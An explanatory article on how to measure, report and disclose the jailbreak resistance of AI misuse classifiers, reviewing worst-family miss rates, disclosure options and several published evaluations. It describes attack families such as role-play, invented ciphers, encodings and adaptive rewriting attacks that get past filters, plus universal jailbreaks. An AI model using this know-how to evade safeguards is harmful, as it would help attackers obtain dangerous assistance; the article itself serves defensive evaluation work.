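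Averages are also more precise than rates for single families. In the worked example, the 95% Wilson interval is 4.1% to 6.9% for the pooled miss rate and 46% to 72% for ciphers, assuming prompts are independent. The highest observed rate also tends to be too high by chance when several families have similar true rates. Neither problem matters much here, since even a 46% miss rate is a serious failure, but both would matter if the worst family had a miss rate of 8%.

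### The reward for testing fewer families

The most serious objection to the worst-family rate is that it discourages developers from testing more families, since each added family can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose each family has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of being one that the classifier misses more than half the time. The chance of finding at least one such family is 34% for a developer who tests four families, 72% for one who tests 12 and 96% for one who tests 30. If customers or regulators judge developers by the maximum, the developer who tests the most families will usually appear to have the worst classifier.

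Economists have studied a similar problem with product safety. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) found in a theoretical model that mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know. But firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information.

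Neither model is about AI, and a developer has other reasons to look for weak families, such as wanting to fix them. But it could test many families privately and publish results for only a few. Requiring developers to publish their worst result therefore isn't enough if they also choose what to test.

Averages have the opposite fault, because a developer can improve them by adding easy families. Four more families with miss rates of 1% would lower the unweighted mean in the worked example from 17% to 9%. Another 1,000 prompts with a miss rate of 1% would lower the pooled rate from 5.3% to about 3.2%.

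Some summaries fall between an average and a maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, used goodness@0.1, which is the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. With ten techniques and pass-or-fail grading, only the most successful technique for each request counts, so the failure rate is the same as the union. With 100 techniques, of which only one works on a given request, the top ten include nine failures and the request counts as 90% safe. This measure is less sensitive to a single odd result, but a tester can still raise the score by adding techniques that don't work.

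### A fixed list from outside

These figures all depend on which attack families the tester includes, so someone other than the developer should choose the families. If every developer faces the same list, each has the same number of chances to get a bad result, and none can gain by testing fewer families. Biometric certification already works this way to some extent. The FIDO Alliance sets the number of spoof species in its tests, so a vendor can't improve its worst result by asking for a shorter test. In 2021, the Alliance raised the number of harder, Level B species from six to eight.

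The MLCommons benchmark is the nearest equivalent for jailbreaks. Its organizers choose the attacks and keep them secret, so developers can't easily train on them. They also state what the list leaves out. Version 1.0 has at least one attack from each of the eight categories in its classification, but it doesn't cover all 17 narrower mechanisms and excludes multi-turn attacks. The judge couldn't handle the only attack in one category, so the results cover seven of the eight. Readers can therefore tell an untested category from one with a good result.

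The benchmark's overall rate of unsafe answers under attack is 18.65%, but the rate averaged 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 12% to 15% for encoding, direct overrides and two kinds of small text changes. Each category figure is an average over eight models, so a 12% average could mean 96% on one model and zero on the other seven. A developer who uses a shared list therefore still needs the results for its own system.

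A fixed list of attack families goes out of date, and developers may eventually learn what is on it. The organizers can publish dated editions and let developers report extra families separately, without counting them in the headline figure until the next edition. This removes most of the penalty for searching for new families. An outside group can also search for them, since it has no product to protect.

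The headline figures should be the highest miss rate among known families and the highest among novel families at each effort level, with the number of families each figure covers. In the worked example, suppose ciphers are novel and the other three families are known. Automated rewriting needs software, and the other families need only a copied prompt or a translation tool.

| Attacker's effort | Worst known family | Worst novel family |
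| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1: a chat window and public tools | 3% (2 families) | 60% (1 family) |
| Level 2: rewriting software, up to 50 tries | 4% (3 families) | 60% (1 family) |

Level 2 includes the families from level 1. The table shows that an attacker needs no special software to reach 60%, and that the evidence on novel families comes from only one family. The unweighted mean over the fixed list can go beside the table to track changes between versions.

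Separating known and novel families also prevents a misleading improvement. Suppose the developer trains the classifier on ciphers and its miss rate on them falls to 5%. A single worst-family figure would drop from 60% to 5%, although the classifier might be no better at stopping the next new method. In the table, ciphers would move to the known column, and the tester would mark the novel column "none tested" until they tried another new family.

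## Writing the report and deciding what to withhold

A report needs a table with one row for each attack family to support its headline figures. Attackers would find this table the most useful part of the report, so the developer has to decide how much of it to publish.

### The template

| Field | What to record | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version and date | Versions and settings of the classifier and the guarded model, and the test dates | Results for one version may not hold for the next |
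| Operating point | Threshold, measured false-alarm rate and source of the legitimate traffic | A developer can lower any miss rate by flagging more legitimate requests |
| Family list and grouping rule | The frozen list, its date and the written rule | Merging families can hide a weak one |
| Known or novel status | Known, novel or unknown, with the evidence and who checked it | A low miss rate on a known family is weak evidence about new methods |
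| Effort level | What the next attacker needs, including any cap on tries | The worst-family miss rate only applies within a stated level |
| Prompts and templates | The number of each, and how many prompts the tester discarded | Many prompts from a few templates carry little information |
| Miss rate with interval | Misses, rate and 95% interval, counted by attempt or by conversation | A rate from 20 prompts could be far from the true one |
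| Untested families | What the tester left out, and why | Readers may otherwise take a gap for a good result |
| Judge | Who or what decided that attacks worked, with error rates | A poor judge can discard attacks that work |
| Changes after testing | Retraining, fixes, dropped prompts and mistakes found later | The tested system may no longer be the one in use |

Developers don't always test the exact version they release. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, for example, relied partly on red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers and partly on tests of release candidates. Results also depend on the model's settings. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, lists the reasoning level used for each model because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

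The same report shows why there should be a field for untested attack families. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. The finding that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack therefore applies only to prompts written in advance.

The report should also state which human-labeled answers were used to check the judge. The MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a sample that people had labeled. At that rate across the whole benchmark, it would have counted at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, but the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labeled sample was presumably harder to judge than the rest, so its error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

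The last field is for admitting mistakes. After running their tests, Maple and colleagues found that one attack had used a model from the test panel to write its prompts, which may have made that model look weaker. They kept the result, disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

### Two completed entries

Suppose a tester ran version 3.2 of a classifier in front of Model A on October 5–9, 2026. At a threshold of 0.71, the classifier flagged 0.9% of fresh legitimate traffic. The tester tried no multi-turn attacks. Each attack family would normally be a row, but the table shows two families as columns to fit the page.

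| Field | Known family | Novel family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Role-play: the prompt gives the model a character who ignores the rules | Invented cipher: the prompt explains a new code and makes the request in it |
| Evidence for status | The training data has 3,000 examples | An outside evaluator searched the training data, stored examples and hand-written rules and found none |
| Effort level | 1: a chat window and a published template | 1: a chat window and a published method |
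| Prompts tested | 400, from 100 templates | 50, from 25 ciphers |
| Prompts discarded | 120 | 40 |
| Missed | 4 | 30 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 1% (0.3–3.5%) | 60% (44–74%) |
| Judge | A language model that caught 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, in a sample of 200 | People graded all 90 answers |
| Changes after testing | None | On October 20, the developer added 500 cipher prompts to the training data |

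The intervals assume a correlation of 0.3 between prompts that share a template or cipher. Under that assumption, the 400 role-play prompts give about as much information as 210 independent prompts, and the 50 cipher prompts give about as much as 38.

The 60% figure no longer describes the current classifier after the October 20 change, but it should stay in the report as a dated result for a novel family.

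### Would the table help attackers?

Publishing these entries would tell attackers to use invented ciphers. FAR.AI's results suggest that this kind of knowledge can be valuable. Its testers had 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas and encodings, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tried 1,000 random variants on each model, plus 500 from an experienced red-teamer who knew which blocks tend to work. About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. (A universal jailbreak here is one that works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons.)

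Hiding the name of a well-known method achieves less, because an attacker can try every published method. Trying each of 12 methods five times would take only 60 attempts. If the classifier misses 60% of cipher attacks and attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five cipher attempts gets through. The provider might ban the account first, but a patient attacker could open another.

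What to withhold therefore depends on how much searching the information would save attackers. Working prompts save the most, and a method's name saves a good deal when there are millions of combinations to try. A miss rate listed under a code number instead of the method's name saves very little, although attackers can still learn from it that there is a weakness to look for.

### NIST's numbered labels

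NIST dealt with the same problem in its face test. Ngan and colleagues first planned not to name any of the attacks, because they wanted developers to build detectors that work on unknown attacks instead of tuning them to the test. They also noted that real attackers don't advertise their methods. After seeing the results, they named three of the nine attack types, the ones that several developers could detect well. The report lists the other six under numbered labels, with their error rates and the number of images. NIST also let each developer submit at most two algorithms, which limited how much developers could learn about the hidden images by resubmitting.

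The rule for naming an attack depended on how many developers could detect it, not on the best result. Type 5 stayed unnamed because only one developer detected it well, even though the best algorithm missed none of those attacks. Naming it could have helped attackers against the other developers' products.

Readers can still use the numbered results to compare algorithms on the same hidden attack and to see that some attacks, such as Type 4, often get past even the best algorithm. But a bank can't tell whether Type 4 requires an expensive prop or something people have at home, or whether a guard would notice it. Outside researchers can't repeat that part of the test either.

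The labels also reveal information that attackers can use. All nine attacks are public, so an attacker can list the published methods and cross off the three that several developers detect well. Trying every remaining jailbreak would take little effort.

A report on one classifier can't follow NIST's rule exactly, because there is only one developer. It could name the families whose upper bound is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, and replace the names of the rest with codes. In the example, the report would name role-play but list ciphers as "F11, novel, level 1, 60% (44–74%)". It would also have to leave out the note about the 500 cipher prompts, because that note would reveal what F11 is.

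### Choosing how much to disclose

| Option | What readers can check | What attackers learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Everything, including the prompts | Which methods work, with examples | Developers can train on the prompts |
| Coded labels | Miss rates and the number of families | That weaknesses exist | Readers can't tell which weaknesses matter to them |
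| Delayed release after a fix | Everything, but later | Methods that should no longer work on that system | The fix may never come, and other systems may remain vulnerable |
| Full disclosure only to an outside evaluator | The evaluator's conclusions | Very little | Readers have to trust the evaluator |

Full publication suits attack families that the classifier handles well and that attackers already know about. It is hard to justify for a severe weakness that hasn't been fixed. Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. Publishing a weakness is more dangerous for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't fix every copy.

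MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each system but withholds each system's results by attack category. Danger is only part of the reason. Child-safety experts said that separate results for each system on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organizations that respond to it, but Maple and colleagues decided to wait until they could include margins of error. A developer that has reliable margins of error has less reason to withhold its own results by category.

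*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a long-standing practice in computer security, in which researchers keep a flaw quiet for a few months so that the company can fix it, then publish. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.) OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programs for biological and chemical jailbreaks instead bar researchers from publishing without permission, and Anthropic's does so even after the jailbreak is fixed. By contrast, anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing.

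Many companies have no process that could start a disclosure period. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the company behind Grok, with evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

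A jailbreak family is also harder to declare fixed than a software bug. Training on ciphers might reduce the miss rate from 60% to 5% for the ciphers in the test, while similar ciphers still get past the classifier. The report should therefore set a target for the miss rate on fresh prompts, such as an upper bound of 5%, before describing a family as fixed.

Disclosure to an outside evaluator can lead to fixes even if the public learns few details. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the biology safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The access OpenAI gave it included versions of the models that don't refuse and the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and in response OpenAI changed the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers.

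A developer can combine these options. FAR.AI published a redacted report, sent the full version to frontier companies before release, and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established researchers. A classifier developer could publish a coded table immediately, give an outside evaluator the names and prompts, and publicly name each attack family once the weakness is fixed. Naming should also have a deadline, because otherwise a developer could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by not fixing it. If a family is still dangerous at the deadline, the evaluator should decide whether to extend it, since the developer has an interest in keeping the weakness secret.

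### Checking that coded families stay the same

Coded labels make it easy for a developer to hide a bad result. They could drop F11, or keep the label and replace the invented ciphers with Base64. A less obvious change could also work. In the earlier example of merged encodings, adding 180 easier prompts cut the miss rate from 90% to 10%.

One safeguard is to publish a cryptographic hash of each family's file before the test. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file but doesn't reveal the contents. The file should contain the code number, definition, prompts and some random text. Without the random text, an attacker could guess the contents of a short file, hash the guess and see whether it matches. After the test, an evaluator with access to the files recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

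Matching hashes show only that the files haven't changed since publication. The developer could still have tested other families privately and left out the worst. To make this harder, the evaluator should choose some of the families and inspect the records of earlier tests. Maple and colleagues similarly argue that verification should rely on retained evidence and independent review, not only on developers' assurances.

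Code numbers should also be permanent. NIST used the same numbers in both of its tests, so a reader can see that Types 2, 5, 6 and 9 are missing from the impersonation results and find them in the evasion results. A classifier report could account for every family in the same way. If the last edition had 12 families and the developer has since added two and retired one, the new edition should have 13, plus the retired family's last result and the reason for dropping it.

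The evaluator should rerun every family if possible. If the developer has misreported one of 12 results, an evaluator who reruns three at random has only a 25% chance of catching it.

### Using the table to make a decision

A miss rate of 60% sounds bad, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for that decision:

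1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including any that limit who can use the system or keep the defenses up to date.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The family table belongs in the third step, but the developer needs to set the pass mark in the first step. For example, it could require an upper bound of 5% for every level 1 family. The cipher result would then fail, and the developer couldn't argue afterward that ciphers don't count.

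The right pass mark depends on how much a missed jailbreak helps an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. In the paper's hypothetical example, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person spends evading the safeguards. The developer also adds time for account bans, which it tests separately. This produces a curve of how much time an attacker needs to get a given number of answers.

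The next step is to estimate the risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts at serious harm per year, D is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers take longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from an unguarded model. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer, and some attackers will give up before they get that far. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if it had never released the model, and releases the model only if the increase is below its limit.

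Pooling the families can badly distort E(r). Suppose a project needs 100 answers and would take ten working days with an unguarded model. Each attempt takes five minutes, and attempts are independent. In the earlier four-family test, the pooled miss rate was 5.3%, which implies about 1,890 attempts, or 20 extra eight-hour days. An attacker who uses only ciphers, which have a 60% miss rate, needs about 167 attempts, or less than two extra days. Based on the pooled rate, we would expect someone willing to spend three working weeks to give up, but they could finish in that time using ciphers.

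Real attackers also have to find the method and may be banned for flagged attempts, so this isn't a substitute for timing red-teamers. The developer should still give the red team the uncoded table, because Clymer and colleagues require the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers would, and attackers may learn about the weak family from one another.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and has a month to respond if risk is heading above the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and takes three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month is fast enough. That result depends on invented figures for a project that takes an attacker weeks. If an attacker could do serious harm with a handful of answers, a month would be too slow. They call their risk estimate a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters",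 so a developer shouldn't treat an estimate just under the limit as proof of safety.

### When to redo the report

| Change | What to redo |
| --- | --- |
| New guarded model | Check again which attacks work, then test every family |
| New classifier version | Test every family and measure false alarms again |
| New threshold | Recalculate every miss rate and the false-alarm rate |
| Newly found family | Test it, add a dated row and update the headline figures |
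| New judge | Grade the answers again, including those from discarded attacks |

A new model can improve in one area and get worse in others. Using the red-teamer's variants, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Anyone who retested only biology would have thought the new version was safer overall.

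Thresholds change for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If it reduced the margin to cut false alarms, the old miss rates would no longer apply. A tester who has stored every prompt's score can recalculate the miss rates without running the classifier again.

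The report needs updating promptly when a new attack family is found, even if the system hasn't changed. The AI Security Institute includes the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that affect when to test. Until the tester has results, the report can list the family as untested, using a code number if its name would help attackers.

Some classifiers change too often for a full report each time. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. It could automatically rerun the stored prompts after each update and publish a new full report if any attack family's miss rate rises above the upper end of its published interval. Each full report still needs fresh prompts and at least one new family.

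## Checking published robustness claims

Many published claims about jailbreak resistance give a headline figure without a full table of attack families. A reader can still work out what such a claim supports by asking seven questions:

1. What did the testers attack: the classifier alone, or the whole service, including the model's own refusals?
2. What counts as one success? It might be a prompt that gets past the classifier, a harmful answer, or a method that works on many requests.
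3. Which attack families have their own miss rates?
4. Was any family new to the classifier, and who checked?
5. How much effort did the attackers make, and could they change their approach after a block?
6. How often did the same system flag legitimate requests?
7. Did the classifier do the blocking itself, using only what it would see in real use?

Sometimes one or two questions are enough. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a block rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier. A reader can learn from the third and fourth questions alone that this rate covers only one known technique.

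The fifth question matters because attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that did well on a fixed set of attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore reports only results from attackers who know which defense they face.

For the sixth, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four models on encoded prompts. Their scores were within 0.08 of each other on harmful requests but spread across two-thirds of the range on harmless ones. The models looked equally safe until the testers checked whether each was reacting to the request or just to the encoding, and the same check works for classifiers.

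The seventh comes partly from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail were actually caused by it. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text filled a slot inside the defense. A tester could make this kind of mistake by giving a filter the plain harmful request when a deployed filter would receive only the disguised version, and using a stronger attack wouldn't expose the error.

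### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The first version's 95% block rate comes from a fall in the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which Anthropic reported in 2025:

1 − 4.4/86 = 95%

This calculation leaves out attacks that the model would have refused anyway, so it is a better answer to the seventh question than many block rates are. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

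Anthropic's summary is weakest on the third question because it gives no miss rate for any attack family. A 4.4% success rate could mean that every family occasionally gets through, or that one family makes up 4.4% of the test and gets through every time.

Readers also could not have inferred from the 95% figure that the system was vulnerable to scattered requests and disguised answers, the two weaknesses red-teamers later found. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has replaced the system it describes.

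The headline result for the 2026 system comes from human red-teaming. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says this vulnerability rate is the lowest of any technique it has evaluated.

Finding only one vulnerability in the newer system is good evidence that it is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the first version, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The newer system received only 22% of the combined queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every query were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that the newer one had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities.

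The number of attempts is also an odd denominator, because a red-teamer who rewords one failed idea a thousand times adds a thousand attempts, while someone who thinks for an hour and then tries one good idea adds one. Hours are probably a more useful measure of effort, although they don't capture skill.

Red-teamers can invent methods, so this test may have covered attack families that were new to the classifier. But Anthropic's summary doesn't list the methods they tried, so a reader can't tell which families they didn't test. The result supports the claim that serious weaknesses were rare and hard to find in 1,700 hours, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the miss rate for any family.

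### What a search for universal jailbreaks adds

A table of results by attack family and a search for universal jailbreaks can lead to different conclusions about which weakness is worse. Suppose a tester tries 20 templates from each of two families on the same set of requests.

| | Family A | Family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What gets through | Each template works on 10% of requests | One template works on every request, and the other 19 never work |
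| Family miss rate | 10% | 5% |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Family A has the higher miss rate, but an attacker with a long project would prefer the one good template from family B, because it works on every question and the attacker can share it. Family B's miss rate hides this template by averaging it with 19 that fail, much as a pooled rate hides a weak family. A family's row could therefore also give the success rate of its best template, measured on fresh requests.

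A search can also find attacks that a table misses, since a table covers only methods someone has already listed. But software can rerun the tests in a table overnight, while nobody can repeat 1,700 hours of red-teaming each time a developer retrains a classifier.

If ten beginners spend an afternoon looking for a universal jailbreak and find nothing, that is very little evidence that the classifier is robust. So a report of a failed search should give the red-teamers' hours, experience, pay and access, what they knew about the classifier, and how many requests a jailbreak had to work on to count as universal.

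### BELLS and its three families

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark for filters from the French AI safety organization CeSIA. Its testers started with 990 plain prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful ones, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. The disguises came from three families:

- Syntactic transformations, such as Base64, change how the text is written.
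- Narrative jailbreaks put the request inside a story or scenario.
- PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request.

The tests, run in January and February 2025, covered filters that check prompts. One of these filters, LLM Guard, did well against PAIR and a narrative method called DeepInception, but it caught none of the prompts encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal.

Filters also missed harmful requests that weren't disguised. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught 0% of them in some of the most dangerous subjects, including malware. Some filters flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, apparently because they had learned what jailbreaks look like but not what makes a request harmful.

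These results are more informative than the benchmark's overall score, which weights three rates:

score = 0.25 × disguised harmful prompts caught + 0.25 × plain harmful prompts caught + 0.5 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A filter that flags either everything or nothing scores 50%. A filter that flags every jailbreak template and nothing else scores 75%, because the score leaves out harmless requests inside templates. If the three families count equally, missing one of them completely lowers the score by only about 8 percentage points.

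CeSIA says the filters failed on encodings because they hadn't been trained on those methods. That's plausible, but a filter can also do badly on a method it was trained on, so we can't tell whether the filters were trained on these attack families without information about the training data.

The article's main claim is that general-purpose language models, asked only whether a prompt was harmful or benign, beat the specialized filters. The evidence supports this for the products and models tested in early 2025. A vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but that test had only 100 prompts, so the gain is a few prompts at most.

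CeSIA also found that models' responses often contradicted their own classifications. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a prompt it classified as harmful or refused one it classified as benign. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a classifier.

### Ten attacks and six filters

A later study, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports results that sound much more encouraging. It tested ten attack methods against six filters, with seven language models behind them. It paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a history of bomb technology. The main finding is that nearly every method can be detected by at least one filter.

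The table shows five of the methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Each filter's miss rate is the share of attempts in which it flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. GradSafe checks only prompts, so its miss rate is the share of attempts in which it didn't flag the prompt. OpenAI's o3 is a general-purpose reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter.

| Method | Success with no filter | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | GradSafe | InjecGuard | o3 |
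| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAA | 98% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 88% | 34% | 10% | 14% | 58% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 35% | 5% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 49% | 21% | 6% | 6% | 82% | 1% |
| Code Chameleon | 12% | 81% | 45% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on plain harmless prompts | | 5% | 6% | 12% | 6% | 14% |

The sixth filter, Prompt Guard, missed almost no attacks in most of the tests, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless prompts. "At least one filter detects it" would therefore be true of any prompt, whether or not it is an attack.

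The headline claim still holds without Prompt Guard because of o3, which never missed more than 9% of attempts across all the methods and models. Its 14% false-alarm rate was measured on harmless prompts about dangerous topics, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger it less often. But o3 cost about one cent per sample, or nearly $100,000 a day for a service with 10 million exchanges a day. An operator who can't afford that has to choose among filters that each miss a large share of the attempts made with at least one method.

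The miss rates also include attacks that don't work. DeepInception never succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, yet GradSafe has an 85% miss rate on it. Code Chameleon's high figures in the table have the same problem, since only 12% of those attempts would have succeeded against Vicuna.

Some of the published figures can't be right. If a filter flags a prompt, that attempt can't count as a miss, whatever happens to the answer. On Mistral-7B, Prompt Guard flagged 97% of ReNeLLM prompts, so its overall miss rate could be at most 3%, but the paper reports 25%. Several other entries fail the same check. The rows above pass it, and the errors don't seem large enough to overturn the main finding, but a single cell isn't reliable on its own.

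The most important result comes from a small test of an adaptive attacker. TAP normally rewrites a prompt until a judge rates the attack successful. Xin and colleagues changed it to continue until the answer also got past OpenAI Moderation. With that filter in place, TAP's success rate against Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter.

Xin and colleagues take this as further evidence that filters make jailbreaking harder. They do, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is little extra work for an automated attack. The headline claim therefore holds for existing attacks that ignore the filter. The study doesn't show that any of these filters would stop someone who tests prompts against it, and it tried the adaptive version of the attack on only one filter.

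### Why these results need not conflict

CeSIA found filters with almost no protection against some families, while Xin and colleagues found that nearly every family has a filter that catches it. Both findings can be true because different filters can miss different families. Suppose one filter catches all role-play and no ciphers, and another does the reverse. Together they cover both families, though each misses one completely. In the content-filter study, for example, GradSafe missed all the Code Chameleon prompts that o3 caught.

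The tests also differed, because CeSIA gave the filters only prompts, while most filters in the other study also saw the answer and so had a second chance to catch the attack. The two teams still agree on more than their headlines suggest, since both found that a capable general-purpose model was among the best detectors.

Prompt Guard's results are harder to explain. It flagged every plain harmless prompt in one study, while in the other study it flagged none of the plain harmful prompts in some subjects. This is probably because Prompt Guard has separate labels for benign text, prompt injections and jailbreaks. A tester who counts "injection" as a flag could get a very different result from one who counts only "jailbreak". The two teams may also have used different versions. Readers therefore can't determine the operating point from the product's name alone.

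### A minimum standard

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests the whole service through its public interface, so it measures the model and its safeguards together. Timm and colleagues use it to propose a minimum standard. Under this standard, developers should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

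The standard is meant only to identify models that lack protections other developers already use, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

Most of the techniques are new variants of published methods. FAR.AI rewrote the public versions because developers often patch the exact prompts that circulate online. Outsiders can't tell which of the techniques a developer trained on. The results can be used to compare how well four companies' services resist fixed versions of these methods, but not how well their classifiers do.

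FAR.AI also has a useful way of studying combined attacks. Its software chose the techniques in each random variant independently, so the researchers could estimate what a technique contributes by comparing the success rates of variants with and without it, without testing every pair. The published chart identifies some techniques only by number, much like NIST's coded attack types.

Many variants of an attack could succeed even if none in a random sample does. By the rule of three, no successes among 1,000 random variants means that the true share is probably below 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible variants, that bound still allows for 300,000 successful ones, and an attacker with a good search method needs to find only one.

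The other concerns the judge. A variant had to succeed on more than 75% of an area's requests to count as universal. On 600 answers that people had labeled, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every variant, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%:

0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75

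In biology the judge missed 33% of the real successes. If it missed them evenly across jailbreaks, even a perfect jailbreak would have a measured rate of only 67%. The errors can't be that uniform, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but they probably still make the counts of universal jailbreaks too low. For models where none were found, it would help to publish the highest success rate that any variant reached, since 5% and 70% would mean very different things.

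### Reading a system card

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Cards often present several kinds of results close together, and only some of them concern misuse classifiers.

| Kind of result | Example | What it helps estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | 13 of 16 people in a virus exercise said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | How much harm a missed jailbreak could do |
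| How the model responds | Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, with mixed results compared with Mythos 5 | How often the model refuses or answers badly |
| How well the safeguards hold | Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | How hard the safeguards are to break |

The first example comes from the card for Anthropic's latest models, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The others come from the card Anthropic published in September 2026 for the previous version. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A good result for Mythos on ordinary harmful requests therefore provides little evidence about the classifiers that guard Fable.

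The statement about critical jailbreaks does concern Fable's safeguards, but it isn't a miss rate. It presumably refers to the top level of Anthropic's published draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testing could therefore find no critical jailbreaks but still find some rated "high".

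The rating also depends on what attackers could do without the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The severity of known jailbreaks can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the classifier still misses the same prompts.

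The Fable 5.1 card also reports that the model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This comparison helps existing customers, but a reader needs the false alarm rates to judge whether better resistance came from a better classifier or a lower threshold.

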